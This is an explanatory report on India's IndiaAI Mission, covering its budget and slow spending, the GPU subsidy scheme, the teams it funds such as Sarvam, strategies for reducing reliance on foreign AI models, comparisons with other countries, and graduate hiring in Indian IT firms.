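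### Where does the money go?

The cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, about $1.1 billion at Rs 94 to the dollar. The split below comes from a government reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament (2024).

| Part of the Mission | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (GPUs) | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre, which supports foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19% |
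| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 19% |
| Training and fellowships | 882.94 | 9% |
| Applications for public problems | 689.05 | 7% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 2% |
| Safety | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1% |

Spending has been slow. A committee of the Parliament of India published these figures in March 2026, in crores of rupees:

| Financial year | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
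|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

The IT ministry asked for Rs 2,000 crore for 2026–27. The finance ministry gave it Rs 1,000 crore because it had spent so little, according to Business Standard (2026). Even if the IT ministry spent all of that and the Rs 800 crore, it would have used only about 18 per cent of the Mission's money by March 2027, three financial years into a five-year programme.

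The government has approved much more money for the IndiaAI Mission than it has paid out. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a February budget analysis, describes more than Rs 1,100 crore of computing subsidies as already disbursed. That is four times what the ministry had spent on the whole Mission by December, so most of the subsidies had probably been approved but not yet paid.

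When the government had chosen only four model builders, Aishwarya Lakshmi T reported that it wanted to nearly double the Mission's budget to about Rs 20,000 crore. The increase does not seem to have happened, since news reports in October 2026 still gave the original figure.

A much larger fund could also help AI companies. The government plans to put Rs 1 lakh crore (a trillion rupees) over six years into its Research, Development and Innovation Fund, which lends to private companies at low interest rates and takes equity in start-ups. But AI companies have to compete for that money with companies in energy, biotechnology, quantum computing and other fields. The government also cut the fund's first-year budget from Rs 20,000 crore to Rs 3,000 crore.

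### How does the GPU subsidy work?

The government does not buy most of the chips. It arranges a low price with private suppliers and pays part of each user's bill:

1. Indian cloud and data-centre companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid sets the price, and other bidders can join if they match it.
2. The companies buy the chips, install them in India and keep ownership of them.
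3. Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, universities and public bodies apply for hours on a government website. Larger requests get a closer review.
4. The government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill. If the applicant is training a foundation model, it pays the full cost, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

The suppliers include Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, so the programme gives Indian developers cheaper access to foreign hardware. In November 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government was finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

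The bids below are for renting one chip with no minimum period, and come from the IT ministry's release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (MeitY, 2025). The last column shows each bid after the 40 per cent subsidy.

| Chip | Lowest bid per hour | Market price per hour | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | Rs 170 | Rs 480 | Rs 102 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | Rs 140 | Rs 645 | Rs 84 |
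| AMD MI300X | Rs 210 | Rs 378 | Rs 126 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | Rs 64 | Rs 110 | Rs 38 |
| Nvidia L4 | Rs 50 | Rs 221 | Rs 30 |

The ministry's market prices probably make the discount look larger than it is. Vaishnaw himself put the global rate at $2.50 to $3 an hour, or about Rs 259, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. An H100 from the Mission is still much cheaper than that, even before the subsidy.

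Officials usually quote Rs 65 an hour. The average bid was about Rs 115, which comes to Rs 69 after the subsidy, so Rs 65 is probably an average across all the chips, including weak ones. A start-up that needs H100s will probably pay more.

### How many of the chips are in use?

The government aimed for 10,000 GPUs and now counts more than 38,000. *Transforming India with AI* (2025), from the government's press office, PIB, describes the same 38,000 as both "onboarded" and "deployed", although GPUs can be signed up before they are installed. In mid-2025, suppliers had signed up 34,381 GPUs, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* found that they had installed only about 17,000 around the same time, and that Jio had not yet installed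 any. These figures are more than a year old, so suppliers may have installed more since.

The bigger problem now is a lack of customers. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," an official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell their spare GPU hours abroad at commercial prices, which means that suppliers in a programme set up to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI may end up renting chips to foreign AI companies.

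For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of use from the suppliers in advance and pass the hours on to applicants. This would give suppliers a reliable income, but it would be expensive. If the government bought every hour at the average bid price, it would pay:

10,000 GPUs × 43,800 hours × Rs 115 ≈ Rs 5,000 crore

That is more than the Mission's entire computing budget, although users would pay some of it back. The government would also bear the loss if the chips sat idle or became obsolete.

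Even when demand is low, not everyone who wants chips can get them. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which is a risk for anyone whose work takes longer. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the GPUs were better suited to running models than to training large ones. He also pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older government supercomputer for AI.

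The government has also ordered its own computer, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), for a state data centre in Delhi. If the ministry is counting operations the way chip makers usually do for AI, that is roughly the capacity of 1,100 H100s.

### What does one training run cost?

Pre-training Sarvam's 105B model took about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. On H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to:

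7.4 × 10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 685,000 GPU-hours

The lowest bid for an H100 reserved for six months was Rs 139 an hour:

685,000 × Rs 139 ≈ Rs 9.5 crore, or about $1 million

An applicant with the 40 per cent subsidy would pay about Rs 5.7 crore, while a foundation-model team with the full subsidy would pay nothing. The same run would cost about Rs 17.7 crore at Vaishnaw's global rate.

Sarvam's computing bill was 26 times the cost of that one run. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a forum post based on IndiaAI data, puts the bill at Rs 246.71 crore for 4,096 H100s, which is almost exactly the price of six months' use at Rs 139 per GPU-hour. The 105B model's final run would have taken about a week of that time, so most of the money presumably went on the smaller model, experiments and later training. A government that wants another Sarvam should therefore budget for the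 whole project rather than just the final run.

### Which teams did the government choose?

The government received more than 500 proposals. It chose Sarvam in April 2025, then Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, and added eight more teams that September. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The table covers the first four teams and three later ones.

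| Team | Selected | Launched by August 2026, according to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | First group | Two large language models; the Indus chat app |
| Gnani AI | First group | A speech-to-speech model |
| Soket AI | First group | None listed |
| Gan AI | First group | None listed |
| BharatGen | Later | Multilingual models |
| Avataar AI | Later | A video-generation model |
| ZenteiQ | Later | None listed |

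Two of the first four teams were missing from the government's list of releases more than a year after their selection, though the list gave examples and may leave some releases out.

BharatGen is the closest India has to a public model builder. It is a consortium centred on IIT Bombay, one of India's leading engineering institutes, and the government was funding it before it joined the Mission's list. According to PIB, its system covers text, speech and images in 22 Indian languages. BharatGen has also released a language model, Param-1, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Extend IndiaAI Incentives to 8 Homegrown Foundational-Model Teams*.

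Backing several teams makes sense when nobody knows which will succeed, and a video model and a speech model don't compete with each other. But 20 teams can't all train large models on this budget, and the researchers they need are scarce.

### What does the state get for supporting Sarvam?

The government first approved a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore for Sarvam, 40 per cent of its computing bill. By February 2026, PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) put the company's financial and computing support from the government at Rs 246.72 crore, or about $26 million. That is almost exactly the whole bill, which is consistent with the full subsidy for foundation models.

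In return, the government is due to receive a small stake in the company. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing the Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that Sarvam had issued debentures to the government. This debt must later convert into shares, which the government expected to amount to 1 to 2 per cent of the company.

At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, so the government could get back roughly what it put in if it sold at that valuation. But it would have to find a buyer, and the valuation could fall. The stake is too small to give the government control over what Sarvam builds or whom it sells to.

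The state doesn't own the models either, because the Mission lets developers keep their intellectual property. But the Mission approved Sarvam's project to build an open-source model, and Sarvam has published its two large models for anyone to use. That access is probably worth more to the public than the shares.

State governments have made their own agreements with Sarvam. Tamil Nadu is developing a research park with the company and IIT Madras that would include a 20-megawatt data centre, and Odisha plans a 50-megawatt computing hub. These facilities could outlast any one AI model, though both were still plans in February.

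### Public language data and services

Bhashini, one of the government's two main services for language technology and data, launched in July 2022 and offers translation and speech tools. By October 2025 it had passed a million downloads, had more than 450 active customers, and had agreed to provide multilingual AI for the railways' public services. The download figure leaves out people who use Bhashini through another service, such as a government website.

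AIKosh, the Mission's data platform, collects datasets and models for developers. In 2025 it had more than 3,000 datasets and 243 models but only about 13,000 downloads, roughly four per item. Either few developers knew about it, or much of the data was not what they needed. AI4Bharat's open datasets are another source of Indian-language data.

The Mission has set aside Rs 199.55 crore for data over five years, less than Sarvam's computing bill for one project. Nishant Sahdev (2026) objects to this balance in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, arguing that competition makes computing cheaper every year without India's help, while India's languages are its real advantage. Subbarao similarly says that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on.

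The argument is persuasive for Santali or Maithili, where data is the main obstacle. It is weaker for programming, where an Indian developer can use much the same public code as everyone else but has far fewer chips. Foreign developers also keep training better models while India waits for computing to get cheaper. Still, recordings of people speaking Maithili will be useful long after today's H100 chips are obsolete. Doubling the data budget would cost less than 2 per cent of the Mission's total, most of which is unspent.

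### Does the government have to buy Indian AI?

No rule yet requires government bodies to choose Indian AI models. However, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign companies' most advanced systems.

Government purchasing already follows a general "Make in India" preference, but it has been hard to apply to technology. The parliamentary committee noted that the IT ministry's own testing and certification arm was compiling a list of equipment and software tools it wanted exempted. Applying the preference to AI would be harder, because officials would have to decide whether a DeepSeek model that Sarvam runs in India counts as Indian, and whether a model that an Indian company adapted from a French one does.

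A purchasing rule could help Indian developers more than another subsidy. The Mission's suppliers don't have enough customers for their GPUs, and a large public buyer would give developers a reason to rent them. But the rule could also force an engineer in a defence laboratory to use a weaker model for serious programming. Limiting it to tasks where Indian models perform well, or where secrecy matters more than quality, would avoid most of that problem.

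### How far does the budget go?

The Mission's computing budget is about $485 million over five years, or $97 million a year. At the six-month price, it could keep about 7,500 H100s running continuously for all five years. Alternatively, it could pay for about 18 projects the size of Sarvam's. That is enough for good models in speech, translation and document reading, and for an Indian language model that a ministry could keep using if foreign companies withdrew theirs.

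The IndiaAI Mission's budget is too small to put India among the leading AI developers. Google's planned data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam alone will cost an average of $3 billion a year, about 30 times the Mission's yearly computing budget. The hub will serve customers as well as any AI training Google does there, but Google has many other sites, so the real gap in computing is much wider.

Sarvam's investors put in $234 million in the first part of this year's funding round, about nine times the government's support. The government helped most at the beginning, when Sarvam needed thousands of chips and had little to show investors. Even a much larger subsidy would not match Google's spending or, by itself, bring back Indian researchers who work abroad.

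### Is the government picking champions without building an industry?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 computing approvals up to 8 October 2026. The subsidies totalled Rs 1,275 crore, and one was worth Rs 18. Developers of foundation models received Rs 1,058 crore, or 83 per cent. Government departments and state-owned companies got 12.5 per cent, and researchers and students got 0.8 per cent. Less than 4 per cent went to everyone else, including start-ups that build applications.

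The two writers want public support to reach companies that make chips, software libraries, security products and applications, as well as those that make models. They point to underground markets that sell stolen AI prompts and responses, some of which reveal passwords or details of banks' internal networks. They argue that India has plenty of demand for products that check whether an AI provider is safe, but few companies that make them.

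Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Singh that India should give its subsidised GPUs to a few deserving teams, because scale matters so much in training the best models. Some concentration is also unavoidable. Sarvam's project cost Rs 247 crore, while a student's experiment might cost a few thousand rupees, so model builders would account for most of the total cost even if the government approved every student who applied.

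The government responds that its shared computing spreads access. Vaishnaw said technology "should not be left in the hands of a few", according to NeGD (2025), the IT ministry's e-governance arm. In August 2026 the government told Parliament that it had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, and that its competitions had led to 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in use at public bodies. It has also defended Sarvam against the charge that the company misused public support to sell access to Chinese models.

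Citing the number of projects does little to answer a complaint about where the money goes. Vaishnaw says he wants India to be the world's capital of AI applications, yet companies that build applications get very little of the computing subsidy. A shortage of GPUs no longer explains this, because the government's own officials say there are not enough customers for them. Giving small users longer leases and a simpler application process would take little away from Sarvam.

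The Mission also has Rs 1,942.5 crore to finance start-ups, with a target of 1,050 companies, or about Rs 1.85 crore each. This part of the programme is best suited to building a wider industry, but Takshashila Institution found that little of the Mission's money was going to anything other than computing. For now, the critics are right about what the government has funded, though its original plan was broader.

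## Is building its own models the best way for India to be less dependent?

Training its own large models would make India less dependent on foreign AI, but it is the most expensive way to do so. Running open-weight models on chips in India would protect more users sooner, and small Indian models would do more for neglected languages. The best argument for also training large models is that India will need people who know how to make them if foreign developers stop publishing good open-weight ones.

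India has at least four possible strategies for becoming less dependent, although Indians usually debate the question as a choice between building models and building applications. Several of the people involved support more than one strategy.

### Train frontier models at home

Raghavan and his co-founder Pratyush Kumar want India to train large models that can eventually compete with the world's best. Their argument has four steps:

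1. AI will affect almost everything Indians do, so a country that can't make it will depend on countries that can.
2. Foreign governments can restrict access, as the United States did in June 2026.
3. India can fully understand the technology only by building it from the foundations.
4. Building a model costs much less than it used to, so a late starter has a chance.

Kumar made the point about cost in Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (2026). In the same interview, Raghavan said Sarvam had $25 million to $30 million in funding and could rank alongside rivals that had spent hundreds of billions, though he accepted that those rivals were clearly ahead. In June he told Business Today that catching up would probably take more investment than India has now, and asked policymakers and investors to back a handful of "national champions".

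People outside Sarvam also support them. Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog, rejects the idea that India must choose between research and applications in *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026). Without its own research, she says, India would only be spreading "imported intelligence". She asks what would happen if the supply stopped once hospitals, schools and government offices relied on it.

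The brokerage Bernstein called AI "the next fighter jet", according to IANS's *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026). But it suggested specialised models for fields such as healthcare and defence, which would cost far less than a general model that could match Claude or ChatGPT.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On H100 chips running at 30 per cent of their peak, at the IndiaAI Mission's six-month price, the same run would cost:

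5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 460 million GPU-hours

460 million × Rs 139 ≈ Rs 6,400 crore, or about $680 million

That is more than the Mission's five-year computing budget, and it covers only a single run of a model that is already 17 months old. Sarvam's 4,096 chips would need almost 13 years to finish that run. Newer chips and better methods would cut the cost, but experiments would add to it. Sarvam's computing bill was 26 times the cost of its largest model's final run. *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round* (Krishnadevan, 2026) called the $234 million that Sarvam raised in June "a drop in the ocean" by frontier standards.

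Private investors have little reason to pay the rest. In ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026), the network architect Kiran Gajendra writes that an Indian frontier company would have to compete with free American chatbots and free Chinese models. The government could create a market by promising to buy Indian AI. But Gajendra notes that India protected its manufacturers for decades after independence and they stopped improving, so he wants any support to have a firm end date.

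A frontier model trained in India would protect the country well against losing access to foreign AI, at least until it needed new chips to train the next model. It would keep people's conversations in India only if they chose it over ChatGPT, and it would need more data to be good at Maithili.

### Use the best foreign models, from several suppliers

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, has argued against Raghavan's position since at least 2024. Inshorts' *Let the big boys in Silicon Valley build LLMs* quotes him as saying of large language models, "Let the big boys in the Valley do it". Webjosh's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought* reports that in 2025 he said nobody should "lose sleep" over India's lack of one. In his view, if a better model came along, India would simply switch to it.

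He gave the economic reasoning in August 2026, in IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). Models, chips and data centres eventually become commodities, meaning buyers can get much the same thing from many sellers. Competition then pushes prices down, and most of the value goes to whoever uses the technology to solve a problem for a farmer or a patient. India has already built services for hundreds of millions of people on Aadhaar and UPI, so it should be good at applying AI in this way.

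Nilekani is largely right about ordinary models. Their prices have fallen, and a company that needs to summarise documents can choose from dozens. His argument is weaker for the best models, which only a few companies can make. Anthropic charged extra for Fable 5 after a week, which a company selling a commodity usually can't do.

Gajendra compares AI with oil, which India buys from around 40 countries. Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's imported crude before 2022 and became its largest supplier within a year, but its share fell below a quarter after American sanctions on two Russian companies in late 2025. Indian refiners could adjust because other countries sold crude too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, however, are all American. Using all three protects an Indian bank if one of them drops it as a customer, but the US government could order all three to stop serving it.

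In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026), Urvashi Aneja gives a different reason for buying models. She argues that dependence becomes a problem when a country can't negotiate its terms, and that the Indian state is a large enough customer to set some of them. It could refuse to buy any model that hasn't passed independent tests in Indian languages, and keep monitoring the models it uses for important decisions.

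Choosing AI systems by testing them would help with poor service straight away. A helpline for Urdu speakers, for example, would pick Google's speech system over OpenAI's, which makes far more errors. But good tests are scarce. Aneja cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used rigorous methods to compare models.

Buying from several suppliers costs the least. A company pays for what it uses, plus the engineers' time to test a second model and keep it ready. But using several suppliers does little to keep Indians' personal chats out of foreign models' training data.

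### Train small models for Indian languages and tasks

The government's economists favour small models. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey, argues that trying to build the most advanced models would cost too much and would compete with households and industry for electricity and water. It recommends task-specific models that can run on phones and ordinary computers. The Survey came out in January 2026, before the Fable 5 suspension.

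Both sides can find support in the Survey. It calls complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient", which supports Nilekani. But it also says the riskiest path for India is "passive consumption" of foreign AI platforms, as Business Today's *Economic Survey 2026* (2026) reports. The Survey also acknowledges in a footnote that India's current frontier projects will produce valuable know-how.

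The economists tested part of their argument with a simulation of how Indian data centres might grow over ten years. Each simulated company needed finance, electricity and GPUs before it could expand. Many were waiting for finance at first, but later most were waiting for GPUs, even when the economists made finance easier to get. If the simulation is right, subsidies alone can't make India independent, because foreign suppliers decide how many chips it gets.

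The economists present the simulation as a stress test, not a forecast. It doesn't match the experience of the IndiaAI Mission, which has so far been short of customers rather than GPUs. The simulation may describe the 2030s better than 2026.

Small models are very cheap to train. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text, the final run would take:

6 × 3 billion × 2 trillion = 3.6 × 10²² operations

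That is about 33,000 hours on an H100, or Rs 46 lakh ($49,000) at the Mission's price. Even if the whole project cost 26 times as much, as Sarvam's did, it would come to about Rs 12 crore. Collecting good data could easily cost more than the computing.

In Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, the computer scientist Naveen Ashish and the policy researcher Jaijit Bhattacharya respond directly to Nilekani, arguing that India can build language models without billions of dollars. They list methods that reduce the computing needed, such as distillation and removing little-used parts of a model.

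They are right about the cost, but their examples show less independence than they suggest. Distillation copies a large model that somebody has to train first. Nilekani proposed much the same thing in 2024, when he said India should use Silicon Valley's models to create training data for small ones, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. An Indian developer would be safer copying an open-weight model whose licence allows it.

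India can also build small models from its own data. Manabendra Saharia of IIT Delhi has built a prototype with 300 million parameters for analysing satellite images of India, according to Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026). Foreign models of this kind perform poorly on India because they were trained on too little Indian data. He calls it a "false choice" to say that India must either compete at the frontier or only adapt other countries' models.

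Small models best address poor service in Indian languages, and a clinic can run one on its own computer without sending data elsewhere. But they can't replace Claude for a programmer at TCS, so they do little for the part of the economy that a long loss of access to foreign AI would hurt most.

### Run open-weight models on Indian machines

An Indian company can also download a model someone else has trained, adapt it and run it in India. The Rediff columnist Rajeev Srinivasan wants open and small models for Indian conditions, along with at least two sovereign models and tested backup systems for critical services by 2030. Sarvam already sells access to open-weight models through Token Factory. Bordoloi counted six Chinese models among the eight on offer and defended offering them as a practical way to pay for Sarvam's research.

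Developers can't recall a model once it has been downloaded. At four bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so the government could archive every important open-weight model for the price of some hard drives.

Running one costs more. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs two servers, which would cost about Rs 1.9 crore ($207,000) a year at Rs 139 per chip per hour. One copy could serve an office, but serving the whole country would take thousands of servers. Still, a ministry could have a model far larger than Sarvam's running within weeks.

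#### Will new models keep coming?

An archived model slowly goes out of date. That matters little for translating a form into Tamil, but a lot for cybersecurity, where attackers will use newer models. India therefore also needs new releases, and the best open-weight models come from China.

As of July 2026, China's commerce ministry had been meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai for a month about limiting foreigners' access to their best models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), citing Reuters. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts had warned the rules might soon change because Chinese models were catching up with the frontier.

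On 16 October, China's government published a proposal that would let officials restrict exports of AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The proposal would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), so it shouldn't affect copies that Indians already have.

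The proposal also does not cover access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The opposite would be better for India. Indians could still send their questions to a Chinese company's servers, but might not be able to download its best model and keep their questions in India.

Even so, the size limit is about 19 times the size of Sarvam's largest model. Unless officials interpret "world-leading" broadly, Chinese developers could keep publishing models much bigger than anything India has trained.

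It isn't clear that Beijing wants to stop the release of open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and control, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), describes the October proposal as a reminder that Beijing could cut off the supply.

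Developers may also stop publishing models once they have gathered enough data and feedback, according to Sashikumaar Ganesan, founder of the Indian AI company ZenteiQ. He told Shaastra that they publish models because it helps their own business. India's government could also block the use of these models. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly clash on the border.

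If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, India could use those from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Mistral. India is therefore unlikely to lose access to new models entirely, although it might have to accept weaker ones.

Open-weight models still need imported chips. In a chip embargo, India could keep running the models on the machines it already had, but it would have to find other chips before those machines wore out.

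### How do the four strategies compare?

| Strategy | Supporters | Rough cost | Loss of data | Loss of access | Poor language service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train frontier models | Raghavan, Kumar | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one run; probably billions for a lasting programme | Helps only if people switch to the Indian model | Strong protection for finished models; new ones need foreign chips | Helps if the developer collects enough Indian data |
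| Buy from several foreign suppliers | Nilekani, Aneja | Usage fees, plus testing a backup | Contracts protect businesses; most personal users stay exposed | Good against one company's decision; poor against a broad US order | Good in large languages, uneven in others |
| Train small models | Economic Survey; Nilekani | Tens of thousands of dollars for a run; more for data | Strong protection | Strong protection, but only for narrow tasks | The best option for neglected languages |
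| Run open-weight models | Srinivasan, Bordoloi | About $200,000 a year for one copy of a very large model | Strong protection | Strong now, weaker as the models age | Good in Hindi, often poor in small languages |

Small models and hosted open-weight models together deal with most of the problems Raghavan describes, at a price India can afford. They aren't good enough for advanced programming and cybersecurity, where users need the best models. For now, Indian companies can buy those only from American suppliers. An Indian frontier model could replace them only if it came close to matching the American models.

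### What happened in other countries?

Several countries have already tried these strategies. The money in the table covers different things, so the amounts are only a rough guide.

| Country | What it tried | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A private company, Mistral, trains large models | About €2.8 billion from investors by September 2025 | Strong open-weight models, but behind the best American ones |
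| United Arab Emirates | State-backed Falcon and K2 models | $300 million pledged to a foundation for Falcon | An early lead among open models, soon lost |
| South Korea | A contest between five teams to build a national model | About 530 billion won ($390 million) planned | Several large models; two teams out after the first round |
| Switzerland | Public universities trained Apertus | 20 million francs over four years, plus more than 10 million GPU-hours | A fully open model, roughly level with Meta's models of a year earlier |
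| Singapore | SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian languages | S$70 million ($52 million) for the wider programme | Strong regional models built on foreign ones |

**France** comes closest to what Raghavan wants. The French company Mistral began in 2023 and was worth €11.7 billion by September 2025, when the Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder. European governments and companies now have a European supplier of AI models. Other countries gained as well, including India, where Sarvam adapted one of Mistral's models to make Sarvam-M. But Mistral raised more than ten times as much as Sarvam did this year and still hasn't caught up with the leading American companies.

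**The United Arab Emirates** had plenty of money but could not keep its lead. Its Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, was one of the best open models in the world and took about five times as much computing to train as Sarvam's 105B model. Meta and others overtook it within months, and its developers moved on to much smaller models.

Another Emirati team released K2 Think in September 2025 by adapting one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A few months later, the team replaced Qwen with a base model it had trained. India could likewise use a foreign model until its own is good enough.

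South Korea's contest to develop a national model shows how hard it is to define one. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen with its trained parameters. By that standard, Sarvam-M would have failed, but Sarvam's 2026 models would probably have passed. Unlike in India's programme, teams in the contest know in advance when the government will compare them and stop supporting the weakest, so the government is less likely to keep funding teams that fail.

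Switzerland spent little on its model, Apertus, and published everything, including the training data and code. At the IndiaAI Mission's price, 10 million GPU-hours would cost about $15 million, so India could easily afford a similar model. A public body that needed to inspect a model's training data might prefer it to a stronger model from DeepSeek, but most people who use a chatbot on their phone would not.

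**Singapore** first trained small SEA-LION models from scratch, then adapted models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen and further trained on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That version did better on regional languages than many larger open models. Singapore gave up some independence for better quality, but its past changes of base model show that it could switch again.

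None of the five caught up with the leading American companies. The cheaper projects met more of their goals, mainly because those goals were more modest. India may do better because it has more engineers and a much larger home market than most of these countries, but a larger market doesn't make up for a training budget many times smaller than those of the American companies.

India could also share the cost with other countries. BharatGen, the public consortium at IIT Bombay, has joined Project Tapestry, in which seven countries plan to build frontier models together. According to Shaastra, each country would keep control of its own data and computers and could train its own version of the shared model. This might be India's most realistic route to a very large model, although decisions will be harder for seven partners than for one company.

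### What do the two sides really disagree about?

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and the next few years should settle much of it:

- **Will the best models become a commodity?** Nilekani expects them to. If open-weight models keep closing the gap and the best ones get cheaper, he will be right.
- **Will China keep publishing its models?** The final version of the export rules will be the first real evidence.
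- **Can a small budget buy a strong model?** Kumar thinks so. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model will test this, especially in programming.

The rest is about how much insurance is worth. A simple way to estimate the yearly value of having an Indian model is:

value = chance of a long cut-off each year × loss × share of the loss the model would prevent

As an illustration, suppose a long cut-off would cost India's IT exporters $10 billion, about 5 per cent of a year's exports, and an Indian model would prevent a fifth of that loss, beyond what open-weight models could already prevent. If the chance of a cut-off is 1 per cent a year, the model is worth $20 million a year. At 5 per cent, it is worth $100 million, roughly what the IndiaAI Mission has budgeted for computing each year. Spending $680 million a year on frontier training would make sense only if the chance were at least 34 per cent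 a year, or if the model prevented much more of the loss.

Two people could accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether India should build its own models. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back because they could not cope with losing the house. Ghosh and Raghavan see losing access to AI as a similar risk. Ghosh also wants models that carry Indian culture and values, a benefit the formula leaves out. Nilekani would rather spend the money on services people can use now. The choice is hardest for a government that still has to fund clinics and schools, because money spent guarding against an unlikely cut-off can't go to them.

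## Does the advice to students hold up?

Raghavan's advice to experiment, reskill and build AI for India is good for most students who follow it, but it will do little by itself to make India less dependent on foreign AI. Companies want fewer beginners who only write routine code, so learning other skills makes sense, and experimenting has become very cheap. But building large models in India requires a research post, computing power and an employer, which students can't create.

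### Are there fewer jobs for new graduates?

India's large IT firms are hiring again, but slowly. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reports that the five largest firms added 16,055 employees from April to September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The comparison makes 2026 look better than it was, because TCS decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people. TCS also added 13,537 of the 16,055 employees, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), so the other four firms together added only about 2,500.

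Graduates can still get jobs, at least at TCS. About 24,000 joined in those six months, nearly as many as the 25,000 offers the company had made. Its total staff grew by far less, so roughly 10,500 more people must have left than it hired from elsewhere.

Weak demand explains some of the slow growth. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsights, told Das that the five firms, which employ more than a million people, would add fewer than 40,000 this year, the fewest in a decade. Sangeetha (2026) reports in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* that the ratings firm Crisil expects revenue and staff numbers to grow little this year or next. In April, TCS's chief executive said further graduate hiring would depend on demand, according to Malik (2026) in *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*.

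Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Jobs*, surveyed 651 people at IT firms in ten Indian cities between November 2025 and January 2026, with support from OpenAI. Sixty-five per cent said AI had led their firm to hire fewer people, and 24 per cent said it had led to more hiring. Over the previous two years, 55 per cent of firms had cut entry-level jobs and 35 per cent had added them. At mid-level, more firms had added jobs than cut them.

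The survey can't show how many jobs AI removed. It gives a small start-up's answer the same weight as a large company's, and its question about the previous two years covered changes in employment but not their causes.

### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

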